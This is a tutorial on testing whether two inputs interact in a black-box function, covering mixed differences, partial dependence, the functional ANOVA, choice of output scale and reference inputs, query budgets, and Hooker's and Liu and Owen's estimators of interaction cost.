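# Testing whether two inputs interact in a black-box function

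## What it means for two inputs to interact

Two inputs to a function interact when the effect of changing one depends on the value of the other. In *Detecting Statistical Interactions with Additive Groves of Trees*, Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2008) found an interaction between year and location in data on bird abundance. A fatal eye disease was spreading slowly from the northeastern United States to other regions, so the change in bird numbers from one year to the next depended on where the observers were counting.

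When inputs do not interact, a function can be written as a sum of parts that each depend on fewer inputs than the whole. Such a function is called additive, and finding the sum is called discovering additive structure. This is useful in practice because, if an input interacts with no others, its whole contribution is a curve that fits on a single graph. As Friedman (2024) points out in *Function Trees*, a reader can study that curve without worrying about the other inputs.

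A black-box function is one that a person can query with chosen inputs without seeing how it works. Owen (2016), in *Sobol' Indices*, lists programs that compute the lift and drag of a plane's wing, the projections of a climate model and the predicted effects of a malaria eradication strategy. Usually there is no formula, only code, and the code is often slow. A trained machine-learning model is also a black box to anyone who can only send it inputs and read its outputs. Tyagi and Vybiral (2018), in *Learning non-smooth sparse additive models from point queries in high dimensions*, study a mathematical version of the problem, in which an algorithm chooses where to query the function and has to learn a sum whose parts each involve only a few inputs.

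### The definition and a check that needs four queries

The standard definition is about how one could write the function down. Inputs i and j do not interact in f when

f(x) = g(x without i) + h(x without j).

Two inputs do not interact if the function can be written as a sum of two parts, one that leaves out the first input and one that leaves out the second. Each part may use all the remaining inputs in any way. Friedman and Popescu (2008) state the condition in this form in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, and Sorokina and colleagues illustrate it with sin(x₁ + x₂) + x₁x₃. Here x₁ interacts with both x₂ and x₃, but x₂ and x₃ do not interact, because the sine lacks x₃ and the product lacks x₂. So two inputs that each interact with a third need not interact with each other. Inputs can also interact without being multiplied, since adding them inside a curved function is enough.

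Someone who cannot see the formula needs a version of the definition in terms of outputs. Hold every input other than i and j at fixed values, which together make up the context. Choose two values a and a′ for input i, and two values b and b′ for input j. The mixed difference is

f(a,b) − f(a′,b) − f(a,b′) + f(a′,b′).

The mixed difference is the effect of changing input i from a′ to a when input j is b, minus the effect of the same change when j is b′. The first effect is f(a,b) − f(a′,b), and the second is f(a,b′) − f(a′,b′).

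The pair has no interaction exactly when the mixed difference is zero for every choice of values in every context. One direction takes a line: substitute g + h into the four terms and each g and each h appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For the other direction, suppose the mixed difference is always zero, and fix a′ and b′ once and for all as reference values. Rearranging gives

f(a,b) = f(a′,b) + [f(a,b′) − f(a′,b′)].

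The first term on the right does not involve a, and the bracket does not involve b, so the right-hand side is the required sum. Four kinds of query were enough to build it.

For a smooth function of numbers, two inputs interact exactly when the second derivative ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ is nonzero somewhere, because the mixed difference equals the integral of that derivative over the rectangle with corners at the four queried points. Friedman and Popescu say that two numeric inputs interact when the average squared value of this derivative is above zero, and they use differences for categorical inputs.

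A small invented example shows the arithmetic. A model scores loan applications, and for one applicant, with everything else held fixed, the scores are these:

| | No guarantor | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| Does not own a home | 10 | 14 |
| Owns a home | 13 | 17 |

The mixed difference is 17 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 0. Each score in the table is 10, plus 3 for owning a home and 4 for having a guarantor. If the bottom right score is 21 instead of 17, the mixed difference becomes 21 − 14 − 13 + 10 = 4. Owning a home then adds 3 points without a guarantor and 7 with one, and having a guarantor adds 4 points without a home and 8 with one. The gap is 4 either way, so it makes sense to speak of an interaction between the two inputs rather than of one acting on the other. Adding separate scores for home and guarantor can't reproduce the changed table, because any such scores that match the other three cells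 give 17 in the fourth.

If the function is deterministic, one nonzero mixed difference proves that the two inputs interact, but any number of zeros proves only that they did not interact at the points tested.

### Three inputs or more

Three or more inputs can interact in ways that their pairwise interactions do not capture. Sorokina and colleagues say that k inputs have a k-way interaction when f cannot be written as a sum of at most k functions, each of which leaves out at least one of those inputs.

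Their example of the distinction is x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + x₁x₃. All three pairs interact, but the expression is already a sum of three functions that each lack one input, so it has no three-way interaction. The single product x₁x₂x₃ does have one. The mixed difference of x₁ and x₂, computed from outputs alone, distinguishes the two functions. For the sum of products, it is (a − a′)(b − b′), whatever the value of x₃. For the triple product, it is (a − a′)(b − b′)x₃, which changes with x₃. A three-way interaction means that the mixed difference of two inputs depends on the third. Checking this at one set of values takes eight queries, four at each of two values of x₃, and in general a k-way check takes 2ᵏ.

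With every input switched between 0 and 1, the sum of products has a mixed difference in x₁ and x₂ of 1 both at x₃ = 1 and at x₃ = 0, so the two values differ by 0. For the triple product, the mixed difference is 1 at x₃ = 1 and 0 at x₃ = 0, so the values differ by 1. The definition of interaction covers every context because someone who tested the triple product only at x₃ = 0 would find no interaction between x₁ and x₂ at any of their values, even though they interact when x₃ = 1.

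It also follows that three inputs can have a three-way interaction only if all three pairs interact. If x₁ and x₂ did not interact, f would be the sum of a function that doesn't depend on x₁ and one that doesn't depend on x₂, so x₁ and x₂ could not have a three-way interaction with any third input. Sorokina and colleagues use this rule to save work by testing the pairs first, then testing only the triples in which all three pairs were found to interact.

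### Interaction and correlation

People often confuse interaction with correlation, and some authors have used "interaction" to mean correlation, but Sorokina and colleagues call the two ideas "completely unrelated". Correlation describes which input values tend to occur together, while interaction describes what the function does with them. The function f = x₁ + x₂ has no interaction, even when x₁ and x₂ are perfectly correlated. A function that multiplies the scores of two separately thrown dice does have an interaction, although the scores are uncorrelated.

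Interaction and correlation between inputs are separate by definition. A mixed difference depends on the four outputs it compares, not on how often those inputs occur in practice. Correlation does make interactions harder to estimate, because a method that averages over data may rely on combinations of inputs that rarely occur.

### Partial dependence

A function with twenty inputs has too many contexts to compute a mixed difference in each one, so the usual approach is to average. The partial dependence of f on some chosen inputs is the average output when those inputs are fixed and the others vary over the data. To find it for home ownership in the loan model, we take a file of N applicants, set home ownership to "yes" in every row, leave the other inputs unchanged, query the model N times and average the scores. Then we do the same with "no". The procedure also works for pairs of inputs.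 Friedman and Popescu stress that it needs only the function's value at chosen points.

Suppose each partial dependence function has been shifted so that its own average is zero. If inputs j and k do not interact, then

PD(xⱼ, xₖ) = PD(xⱼ) + PD(xₖ).

The equation follows from the definition, because averaging a part without j and a part without k over all the other inputs leaves a function of k alone plus a function of j alone. When the equation does not hold, Friedman calls the difference, PD(xⱼ, xₖ) − PD(xⱼ) − PD(xₖ), the pure interaction component of the pair.

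A nonzero remainder, computed exactly, shows that the inputs interact, but a remainder of zero does not rule out an interaction, because opposite effects can cancel in the average. For example, in x₁x₂x₃, let x₃ be −1 or +1 with equal probability, independently of the other inputs. The function then equals x₁x₂ half the time and −x₁x₂ the other half, so its partial dependence on x₁ and x₂ is zero everywhere, even though the two inputs interact at both values of x₃.

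### The functional ANOVA

Partial dependence leads to a method for splitting the whole function into parts at once. The method began in agriculture as the analysis of variance, or ANOVA. Owen traces it to a 1923 paper by Fisher and Mackenzie on how potato varieties respond to manure, and explains it with hypothetical yields for four varieties under three fertilizers. The average yield is 123.0 kg. Plots with the third fertilizer average 19.4 kg more than that, and plots with the third variety average 17.6 kg less. These differences are called main effects. Adding them to the overall average predicts 124.8 kg for the third variety under the third fertilizer, but the yield in the table is 111.9 kg. The difference of −12.9 kg is the interaction in that cell.

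The same split works for functions, with integrals in place of row and column averages. Statisticians usually credit this extension to Hoeffding's 1948 paper *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, which is about estimates that average one function over many selections from a sample. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' arrived at the same split in 1969 while working on numerical integration. His 1990 paper *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, published in English in 1993, added a sampling algorithm for estimating how sensitive a function is to any group of its inputs, so the split could be used on functions known only through their outputs.

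The functional ANOVA writes f as a constant, plus a main effect for each input, plus an interaction for each pair, each triple and so on. It needs a reference distribution, meaning the distribution of inputs over which one averages, and in its basic form the inputs must be independent under that distribution. Write u for a set of inputs. Herren, Hahn and Alcantara (2026), in *Statistical Aspects of SHAP*, give the recursive definition that Giles Hooker used in 2004, which amounts to

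f_∅ = E[f]

f_u(x_u) = E[f | x_u] − Σ f_v(x_v), summing over every smaller set v inside u, including the empty set.

The component for a set of inputs u is the average of f with the inputs in u held fixed, minus the components for all smaller subsets of u. For a pair, those are the constant and the two main effects. When the inputs are independent, the average E[f | x_u] is the partial dependence on u, before any shifting. A function of d inputs has 2ᵈ components, so a function of ten inputs has 1,024: the constant, 10 main effects, 45 pairs, 120 triples and the larger groups.

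The pair component f_ij(a,b) equals the mixed difference averaged over random draws of a′, b′ and the context from the reference distribution, with a and b held fixed. Fixing a′, b′ and the context at reference values instead gives the pair component of the anchored decomposition. *On decompositions of multivariate functions* (Kuo, Sloan and colleagues, 2010) derives one formula that covers both ways of removing an input, averaging over it or fixing it at a value.

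What averaging buys is a clean split of the variance. Every component except the constant averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. Multiply two different components together, then, and average first over an input that belongs to only one of them; the product averages to zero. The components are uncorrelated, and

Var(f) = Σ σ²_u,

where σ²_u is the variance of f_u. Dividing each term by the total gives shares that sum to one. With dependent inputs the simple recursion no longer delivers this.

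If the four cells of the changed loan table are equally likely, the average score is 14.5. The main effects are ±2.5 for the home and ±3 for the guarantor. The interaction is +1 in the two cells where the answers match and −1 in the two where they differ. Its magnitude is a quarter of the mixed difference of 4. The variances of the three effects are 6.25, 9 and 1, so the interaction accounts for about 6% of the total variance.

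Every interaction of two yes/no inputs has this checkerboard shape when the cells are equally likely. As Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*, this means that AND and OR are both the exclusive-or pattern with main effects added. The two have the same main effects and differ only in the constant and the sign of the interaction.

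### A worked example: x₁ + x₂x₃

Let f = x₁ + x₂x₃, with the three inputs independent and uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. Each input has mean 1/2 and variance 1/12. The average of f is 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. Fixing x₂ and averaging over the others gives 1/2 + x₂/2, and subtracting 3/4 leaves a main effect of (x₂ − 1/2)/2. The other components come out the same way:

| Component | Formula | Variance |
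|---|---|---|
| Main effect of x₁ | x₁ − 1/2 | 12/144 |
| Main effect of x₂ | (x₂ − 1/2)/2 | 3/144 |
| Main effect of x₃ | (x₃ − 1/2)/2 | 3/144 |
| Interaction of x₂ and x₃ | (x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2) | 1/144 |

The remaining components are zero. The total variance is 19/144, and the interaction carries 1/19 of it, a little over 5%.

Six sevenths of the product's variance counts as main effects, even though the formula has no separate term for x₂ or x₃. The intuition, from Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Functional Decomposition*, is that when both inputs are positive, raising one raises the product whatever the value of the other. Since x₃ averages 1/2, raising x₂ by some amount raises the output by half that amount on average. This average change is the main effect of x₂, and the interaction is how far the actual change departs from it.

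More generally, if two independent inputs each have mean m and variance s², their product has two main effects with variance m²s² each and an interaction with variance s⁴. On the interval from 0 to 1, m² is three times s², so each main effect is three times as large as the interaction. If all three inputs instead run from −1 to 1, m is zero, so x₂ and x₃ have no main effects, and the interaction's share of the variance of f rises from 1/19 to 1/4 even though the formula is the same.

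Lengerich and colleagues show that, for any numbers α and β, one can replace the product x₂x₃ with (x₂ − α)(x₃ − β) plus terms that each depend on only one of the two inputs, without changing any output. The formula alone therefore does not determine how much of a function is interaction. The functional ANOVA uses the split that puts as little variance as possible into the interactions, given a reference distribution. The mixed difference for values b, b′ of x₂ and c, c′ of x₃ remains (b − b′)(c − c′) under every such rewriting.

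A product of eight factors behaves much the same way in Sobol′ (2001), *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates*. The main effects of the two important inputs each account for 0.329 of the variance, and their interaction accounts for 0.110. The six minor inputs add 0.021 each, which brings the main effects to about 78% of the total, even though the function has no additive terms.

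Owen gives a more extreme example, a function of 500 inputs equal to 1 divided by (1 + x₁/1! + x₂/2! + … + x₅₀₀/500!). Every pair of inputs interacts because they all appear in the same denominator. Owen estimated the average number of inputs per component, weighted by each component's variance, at 1.0052. A purely additive function would score exactly 1, so all the interactions together account for at most about half a percent of the variance. A small share of the variance means that an interaction has little effect on the output, but it doesn't rule the interaction out.

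Two inputs can interact even if their pair component accounts for none of the variance. For example, in x₁x₂x₃ with x₃ equal to −1 or +1, the component for x₁ and x₂ is zero, and their joint effect is in the three-way component. To include every interaction between two inputs, a variance measure must add the variance of their pair component to the variances of all larger components that contain the pair. This total is called superset importance.

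## Choosing the output scale, the reference inputs and the queries

Before testing whether two inputs interact, the tester has to choose the output scale, the values at which to hold the other inputs, and the form of the queries. Each choice can change whether the test finds an interaction for the same function.

### How the output scale changes the answer

Many classifiers add up evidence and then convert the total into a probability. The total is in log-odds, where a probability p corresponds to ln(p/(1 − p)). Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and two inputs each add 2:

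| | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | −3 | 0.047 |
| First input only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Second input only | −1 | 0.269 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 0.731 |

The mixed difference of the log-odds is 1 − (−1) − (−1) + (−3) = 0, so the inputs are additive on that scale. The mixed difference of the probabilities is 0.731 − 0.269 − 0.269 + 0.047 = 0.24. The curve from log-odds to probability is steepest at a probability of 0.5, so the first input raises the probability by 0.22 on its own and by 0.46 when the second is present.

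Whether a product shows an interaction also depends on the output scale. If x₁ is 1 or 2 and x₂ is 1 or 3, the four products are 1, 2, 3 and 6, and their mixed difference is 2. The mixed difference of their logarithms is zero, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. Lengerich and colleagues applied a family of power transformations to the product and found that the interaction vanished only under the logarithm. Taking square roots, for instance, leaves a mixed difference of 0.30.

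This happens with real measurements too. *Quantitative analyses of empirical fitness landscapes* (2012) includes data on how much antibiotic it takes to stop bacteria with different combinations of mutations. An additive model fitted the logarithms of these concentrations much better than the concentrations themselves, where its errors were systematic. Biologists call interactions between mutations epistasis, and *Contrastive losses as generalized models of global epistasis* (2023) describes how passing a function with few interactions through a single rising curve produces an output with many. Someone who tested such an output pair by pair could report dozens of interactions that all come from the same curve.

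Changing the output scale can also change the sign of an interaction. In *A Tutorial on Interaction* (2014), VanderWeele and Knol give the risk of lung cancer as 0.11% for non-smokers without asbestos exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.5% with both. The mixed difference is almost 3 percentage points, so the interaction is positive on the original scale. But asbestos multiplies a non-smoker's risk by about 6.1 and a smoker's by about 4.7, so the interaction is negative on a logarithmic scale.

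If two inputs both affect a risk, they must interact on at least one of these two scales. If their effects add, the four risks are p, p + a, p + b and p + a + b. For the ratios to match as well, p(p + a + b) would have to equal (p + a)(p + b), but the two differ by ab, which is not zero because both inputs have an effect. VanderWeele and Knol conclude that finding an interaction on some scale is relatively uninteresting, because it only means that both inputs have an effect.

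Some interactions remain under any change of scale. Berrington de González and Cox, in *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), call an interaction removable if transforming the output makes the function additive, and note that an effect that reverses direction is not removable. If a guarantor raises the score of applicants without a home and lowers the score of homeowners, any increasing transformation of the score preserves this reversal, and no additive function can produce it. A reversal is therefore a stronger finding than a difference in the size of an effect.

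### Probability, log-odds or the final decision

Probability is the right scale for questions about how many people an effect reaches. VanderWeele and Knol imagine a drug that raises the chance of a cure from 2% to 5% in one genetic group and from 4% to 10% in another. The ratio is 2.5 in both groups, so there is no interaction on the ratio scale. But 100 doses cure three extra people in the first group and six in the second. If the drug raised the second group's chance to 9% instead of 10%, the ratio would be higher in the first group, but the doses would still cure more extra people in the second.

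Log-odds suit questions about how a model combines evidence, especially when its probabilities are close to 0 or 1. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, Delaunay (2026) tested language models that return probabilities over a fixed set of answers instead of writing text, and noted that a fall in log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 lowers the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. On the probability scale, two inputs that each supply strong evidence can therefore look nearly irrelevant when tested one at a time.

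Delaunay also planted rules in the models' instructions, such as giving a certain answer if a medical note contained either of two code words, and checked whether interaction scores could recover them. For either-word rules, the scores found the right pair and the right sign 97.5% of the time in log-odds and 87.7% in probability. For rules that required both words, probability did better, at 100% against 91.1%. Log-odds magnify tiny changes in probability near zero. For example, a move from 0.0002 to 0.001 is a change of 1.6 in log-odds. The log-odds of a zero probability are infinite, so Delaunay had to cut probabilities off at 0.0001. The percentages come from about 80 evaluations for each kind of rule, on far fewer distinct cases. Log-odds gave no advantage on an ordinary language model tested for comparison.

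The final decision is the right output if the question is what happens to a person. It is a poor guide to the score behind it. Take the two versions of the loan model, one additive and one with an interaction of 4, and suppose that the lender reports only whether the applicant passes:

| | Neither | Guarantor only | Home only | Both | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive score | 10 | 14 | 13 | 17 | 0 |
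| Interacting score | 10 | 14 | 13 | 21 | 4 |
| Decision, pass mark 12 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | −1 |
| Decision, pass mark 15 | No | No | No | Yes | +1 |

Both scores lead to the same decisions at either pass mark, so we can't tell the scores apart from the yes/no answers. The sign of the interaction in the decisions depends on the lender's pass mark. With a pass mark of 25, every answer is no, so the decisions show no interaction. Changing the scale doesn't help, because rescaling an output with only two values changes only the gap between them.

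A tester can sometimes recover the missing detail by varying another input, such as income. Suppose each extra pound of income adds the same amount to the score, whatever the other inputs are. The tester can then find the income at which the decision flips in each of the four cells. The mixed difference of those incomes is zero exactly when the score is additive in home and guarantor. Locating each flip to within a thousandth of the income range takes about ten queries, so the test needs about 40 queries instead of four. The test fails if income interacts with either home or guarantor.

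It usually makes sense to choose the main scale based on the question being asked and to report a second scale as well. VanderWeele and Knol recommend checking both differences and ratios. A scale chosen because it removes the interaction may be hard to interpret. Berrington de González and Cox give the example of a cube root, which makes little sense unless the output represents a volume.

### Where the reference inputs come from

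The tester can take the reference values and the context from a single baseline, from real records or from independent draws.

With a single baseline, such as one typical applicant, four queries are enough to test a pair, but the answer applies only to that baseline. For a product of two inputs, the mixed difference is the change in one input times the change in the other, so it depends on the baseline, as Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues show in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2025). With both inputs at 0.9, the interaction is 0.81 against a baseline of (0, 0) and 0.16 against (0.5, 0.5). It is zero if either baseline value is 0.9, because that input then doesn't change. A single baseline works best when the question supplies one, as when comparing an applicant's file before and after a correction.

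When the reference inputs are real records, as in partial dependence, only the tested pair changes, so the other inputs keep combinations that occur in practice. Independent draws take each input from its own column, ignoring which values appeared together. The basic functional ANOVA requires independent draws, but they can create combinations that no real applicant has.

Herren and colleagues treat a single baseline as a distribution with all its weight on one point. In *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance*, Gao and Zhao (2024) connect the single-baseline and distribution approaches for independent inputs. If the reference point and the comparison point are both drawn at random, the squared mixed difference between them, averaged over many draws and divided by four, gives the superset importance of the pair. In the loan table with the interaction of 4, two random applicants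 differ in both home and guarantor a quarter of the time. The squared mixed difference is 16 in those cases and 0 otherwise, so it averages 4. Dividing by four gives 1, the interaction variance found earlier.

That variance depends on how common each value is. If half of applicants own a home but only 2% have a guarantor, the interaction variance falls from 1 to about 0.08, although the mixed difference is still 4. A lender who wants to know how much the interaction matters across all applicants should use the real frequencies. The mixed difference is more useful for checking whether the few applicants with guarantors are treated differently.

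Herren and colleagues compared four references on the function −2x₁ + 1.5x₂ + 0.5x₃ − 2x₂x₃, at the point where every input equals 1. They computed SHAP scores, which divide the gap between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs:

| Reference | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws centered on 0 | −2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| Correlated draws centered on 0 | −0.47 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
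| Independent draws close to the point itself | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single baseline | −2.00 | 0.50 | −0.50 |

The choice of reference inputs can greatly change the scores. Fumagalli and colleagues prove why the single baseline and the independent draws agree here. If the inputs are independent and the function is a straight line in each input when the others are fixed, a baseline at the average gives the same effects as averaging over the draws. The two methods disagreed on a function with curved terms, where the score of x₂ was 0.31 with independent draws and 1.50 with the single baseline.

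The range of the reference inputs matters as much as their source. Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti show this in *Interactions and computer experiments* with two functions of five inputs. The OR function equals 1 if any input is at least 0.5, and the AND function equals 1 only if all five are. Moving inputs from 0.3 to 0.4 shows no interaction in either function, since both stay at 0. Moving them from 0.4 to 0.6 gives every pair in the OR function a mixed difference of −1.

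In the AND function, as in the product x₁x₂x₃, the result for a pair depends on the context. The same step from 0.4 to 0.6 gives a mixed difference of 0 if the other three inputs are at 0.4, and 1 if they are at 0.6. A tester who suspects a threshold therefore needs more than one context and steps large enough to cross the threshold. Very small steps almost always miss it because the second derivative of both threshold functions is zero everywhere except at the jump.

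### What the system returns, and whether it stays the same

A numerical score is the most informative output, but it may be coarse. Delaunay found that when a language model wrote its probabilities as text, it used only a few distinct values. If a system rounds to the nearest 0.05, each output can be off by up to 0.025 and a mixed difference by up to 0.1, so an apparent interaction of 0.1 or less may be only rounding error.

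A mixed difference requires numbers, so sampled text must first be converted into them. The tester can ask the same question many times and record the share of replies that recommend approval. Borgonovo and colleagues handle random outputs in general this way, replacing the output with its expected value. With 100 replies for each of the four cells in the log-odds example, the standard error of the mixed difference is about 0.08, so these 400 queries would be enough to detect an interaction of 0.24 but not one of 0.05.

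Repeating identical queries shows how much the output varies by chance. Delaunay's locally run models returned the same numbers every time, but services that run models remotely can vary. If repeats differ, the tester needs to compare the mixed difference with their spread, because random errors in all four queries contribute to that difference. Repeats should cover several different inputs, since a model's output may vary little on easy cases but much more near a boundary. Some services also store replies and resend them, which makes a random system look deterministic.

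A system can also change during a test. Delaunay ran the models with Ollama, which returned a "confidence" figure alongside the probabilities, and the formula for that figure changed between two minor versions. For probabilities of 0.896, 0.061 and 0.043, the old formula gives 0.632 and the new one gives 0.844. Someone who ran half the queries before the update could have found an interaction caused by the update. It is safer to run the four queries of each mixed difference close together, in random order, and to repeat a few fixed queries throughout the test to detect changes.

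The wording and layout of a query are also part of the context. In Delaunay's tests, 15.2% of one model's answers changed when two questions were asked in one request instead of separately, and 9.8% of another's changed when the answer options were shuffled. All four queries should therefore be identical except for the tested inputs.

### How many queries the test needs

Herren and colleagues observe that for machine-learning models, each query usually takes little compute and the difficulty is the number of inputs. Physical experiments and slow simulations have few inputs, but each run is slow or expensive. Language models fall in between. Delaunay needed between 13 and 54 seconds to explain one prediction with 512 queries on the faster models. One model took 18 to 29 seconds per query when it reasoned in text first, and at that rate the same job would take roughly three to four hours.

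If queries are rationed, the question has to be narrower. Borgonovo and colleagues list the costs for a function of n inputs:

| Question | Queries | With n = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Does one pair interact between two scenarios? | 4 | 4 |
| How much does each input interact with all the others between two scenarios? | 2n + 2 | 42 |
| Which pairs interact, at N random places? | N(1 + n + n(n − 1)/2) | 211,000 for N = 1,000 |
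| What are all the interactions between two scenarios? | 2ⁿ | 1,048,576 |

### What to write down before the first query

Borgonovo and colleagues suggest settling four things in order: the interaction of interest, whether to measure it at a point, between scenarios or over the whole input range, the set of queries, and the method of calculation. It is worth adding the output scale, the version of the system and the smallest interaction that would matter. Writing these down first also prevents a tester from trying several scales and references and reporting whichever gives the most striking result. For the loan model, using probabilities of approval, the record might look like this:

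| Choice | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does a guarantor change how much owning a home raises the chance of approval? |
| Output | Probability of approval, with log-odds as a second scale |
| Values compared | Home: yes or no. Guarantor: yes or no |
| Context | 500 applicants drawn at random from last year's file, other inputs as recorded |
| System | Model name and version, dates, settings and exact layout of the query |
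| Repeats | 20 identical queries for each of 5 applicants, before the test and again after it |
| Calculation | Average mixed difference over the 500 applicants, and the spread between applicants |
| Smallest interaction that matters | 0.02 in probability |
| Total queries | 4 × 500 + 200 = 2,200 |
| If the system changes | Discard the results and start again |

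## Hooker's method for discovering additive structure

A mixed difference tests one pair of inputs in one context. To describe a whole function, we need a score that covers every context and interactions of every size, and a way to avoid scoring all 2ᵈ subsets of the d inputs. Giles Hooker proposed both in *Discovering Additive Structure in Black Box Functions* (2004). His score for an interaction is the error caused by deleting it from the function. If deleting all the interactions causes little error, the function is close to a sum of curves that a reader can plot one at a time. Otherwise, the reader can use the scores to find which inputs to study together.

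### The error from deleting an interaction

Hooker starts from the functional ANOVA with independent inputs. Choose a set of inputs u, and delete the component for u along with every larger component that contains u. Write G_u for the sum of the components that remain. The L2 cost of exclusion is the average squared error of this reduced function:

C(u) = E[(f − G_u)²].

For a single input, G_u is f averaged over that input, as Herren and colleagues show. For a pair,

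G_ij = (f averaged over xᵢ) + (f averaged over xⱼ) − (f averaged over both).

Averaging over xᵢ removes every component that contains xᵢ, and averaging over xⱼ does the same for xⱼ. Components that contain neither input appear in both averages, so the last term subtracts one copy.

For f = x₁ + x₂x₃, again with inputs uniform between 0 and 1, deleting the interaction of x₂ and x₃ leaves x₁ + x₂/2 + x₃/2 − 1/4. The error is (x₂ − 1/2)(x₃ − 1/2), and its average square is 1/144, the interaction variance found earlier.

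The larger components must also be removed, because they can produce the joint effect on their own, as in the earlier example of x₁x₂x₃ with x₃ equal to −1 or +1.

The cost has a simple formula. The error f − G_u is the sum of the deleted components. Squaring that sum gives the square of each component plus products of different components, and those products average to zero when the inputs are independent. What remains is

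C(u) = Σ σ²_v, summing over every set v that contains u.

This is the superset importance of u. In *Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices*, Owen (2012) credits Hooker with using it to measure the effect of dropping interactions from a black-box function.

G_u is also the best approximation to f without the interaction. Its error is the sum of the deleted components, each of which averages to zero over any one input in u, so the error does too. If a function h leaves out one input in u, averaging the product of h and the error over that input gives zero. The error is therefore uncorrelated with h, and adding any multiple of h to G_u can only increase the squared error. So C(u) is the smallest squared error that any sum of functions, each missing one input in u, can achieve. It is zero exactly when such a sum reproduces f, apart from inputs that the reference distribution never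 produces.

Both results rely on independent inputs. Hooker extended the approach to correlated inputs in 2007.

### Why larger interactions never cost more

Every set that contains x₁, x₂ and x₃ also contains x₁ and x₂, so every variance summed in the triple's cost is also summed in the pair's. Since variances are never negative, the triple's cost can't exceed the pair's. The same is true of the other two pairs, so a triple's cost is at most the lowest cost among its three pairs.

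This property is called monotonicity, and it quantifies the earlier rule that a three-way interaction requires all three pairs to interact. If a pair has zero cost, a search can skip every larger set that contains it. With 20 inputs, that is 2¹⁸ − 1 = 262,143 sets.

The variances of the individual components don't have this property. For the function x₁x₂x₃, where x₃ is −1 or +1, a search that pruned by component variance would drop the pair x₁ and x₂ and never reach the triple.

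In practice, a tester also prunes pairs whose removal loses a small but nonzero share of the variance. Every deleted component contains at least one pruned pair, so the total variance lost is at most the sum of the losses from removing each pair alone. With 20 inputs there are 190 pairs, and pruning all of them at 0.1% of the variance each could lose up to 19%. A tester should therefore check this sum as well as apply a threshold to each pair.

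### Estimating the cost with four queries per draw

Calculating G_u directly requires nested averages. Sorokina and colleagues criticize Hooker's approach as computationally demanding because it evaluates the function on a full grid of values for the tested inputs. For a pair of inputs, using 20 values of each and 100 contexts would take 40,000 queries.

Ruixue Liu and Art Owen published a cheaper estimator in 2006. For a pair, draw two independent inputs x and z from the reference distribution. Query x itself, x with its value of input i taken from z, x with its value of input j taken from z, and x with both taken from z. The four outputs give one mixed difference Δ. Repeat for n draws, and estimate the cost as

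Ĉ(i,j) = (1/4) × the average of Δ².

The factor of a quarter comes from the four terms in Δ. Components that lack i or j cancel, leaving r, the sum of the components that contain both. Δ is r at the first point, minus r at the second and third, plus r at the fourth. The square of each term averages C(i,j). Any two of the points differ in their value of i or of j, and r averages to zero over each of those inputs, so the cross-products average to zero and E[Δ²] = 4C(i,j).

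For a set of k inputs, the same reasoning gives 2ᵏ queries per draw and a divisor of 2ᵏ. A term must have a minus sign if an odd number of inputs has changed and a plus sign otherwise.

For x₁ + x₂x₃, the mixed difference Δ of x₂ and x₃ is (b − b′)(c − c′). The averages of (b − b′)² and (c − c′)² are each twice the variance of a uniform input, or 1/6, so the average of Δ² is 1/36. A quarter of that is 1/144, as before.

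The number of draws needed depends on the variance of Δ². The average of (b − b′)⁴ is 1/15, so the average of Δ⁴ is 1/225. The variance of Δ² is therefore 1/225 − 1/1,296, which is 4.76 times the square of its mean. The relative standard error after n draws is √(4.76/n), so reducing it to 10% takes 476 draws, or about 1,900 queries. Reducing it to 1% would take a hundred times as many.

Detecting an interaction can take much less computation than measuring it. Owen notes that an estimate that is never negative and is correct on average must be exactly zero when the true value is zero. For a deterministic function, one nonzero draw is therefore enough to show an interaction, unless it comes from rounding error.

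A zero estimate is weaker evidence of no interaction when a value is rare. In the loan model, half of applicants own a home and 2% have a guarantor. Two random applicants differ in both respects only 1.96% of the time, so 100 draws have a 14% chance of missing the interaction completely. Measuring it to within 10% takes about 5,000 draws. With yes/no inputs, it is better to query all four combinations in each context and multiply the average squared mixed difference by p(1 − p)q(1 − q), where p and q are the shares of applicants with a home and with a guarantor. The mixed difference is 4 in every context here, so a single context gives the exact answer of 0.078.

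### A cheaper estimator and its drawback

Owen also derives a version that needs only three queries per draw for a pair. It queries the function at one point, then with only input i changed, and then with only input j changed. It multiplies the two changes in output from the original point. The average of this product over many draws is again C(i,j).

All the pairs can share these queries. With 20 inputs, the starting point and the 20 single changes are enough to score all 190 pairs, so each draw takes 21 queries. The four-query estimator takes 211 because it also requires a query for each pair changed together.

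In the three-query version, however, main effects no longer cancel within each draw. For x₁ + x₂x₃, it takes about 23,000 queries to reach a 10% standard error, twelve times as many as the four-query estimator. Adding x₂ and x₃ as separate terms, which gives x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₂x₃, leaves the interaction unchanged, so the four-query estimator still needs about 1,900 queries, but the three-query version now needs about 970,000. The three-query version can also return nonzero values for a pair that doesn't interact, so a single draw can't show whether the pair interacts. It is most useful for a first look at a function with many inputs and weak main effects.

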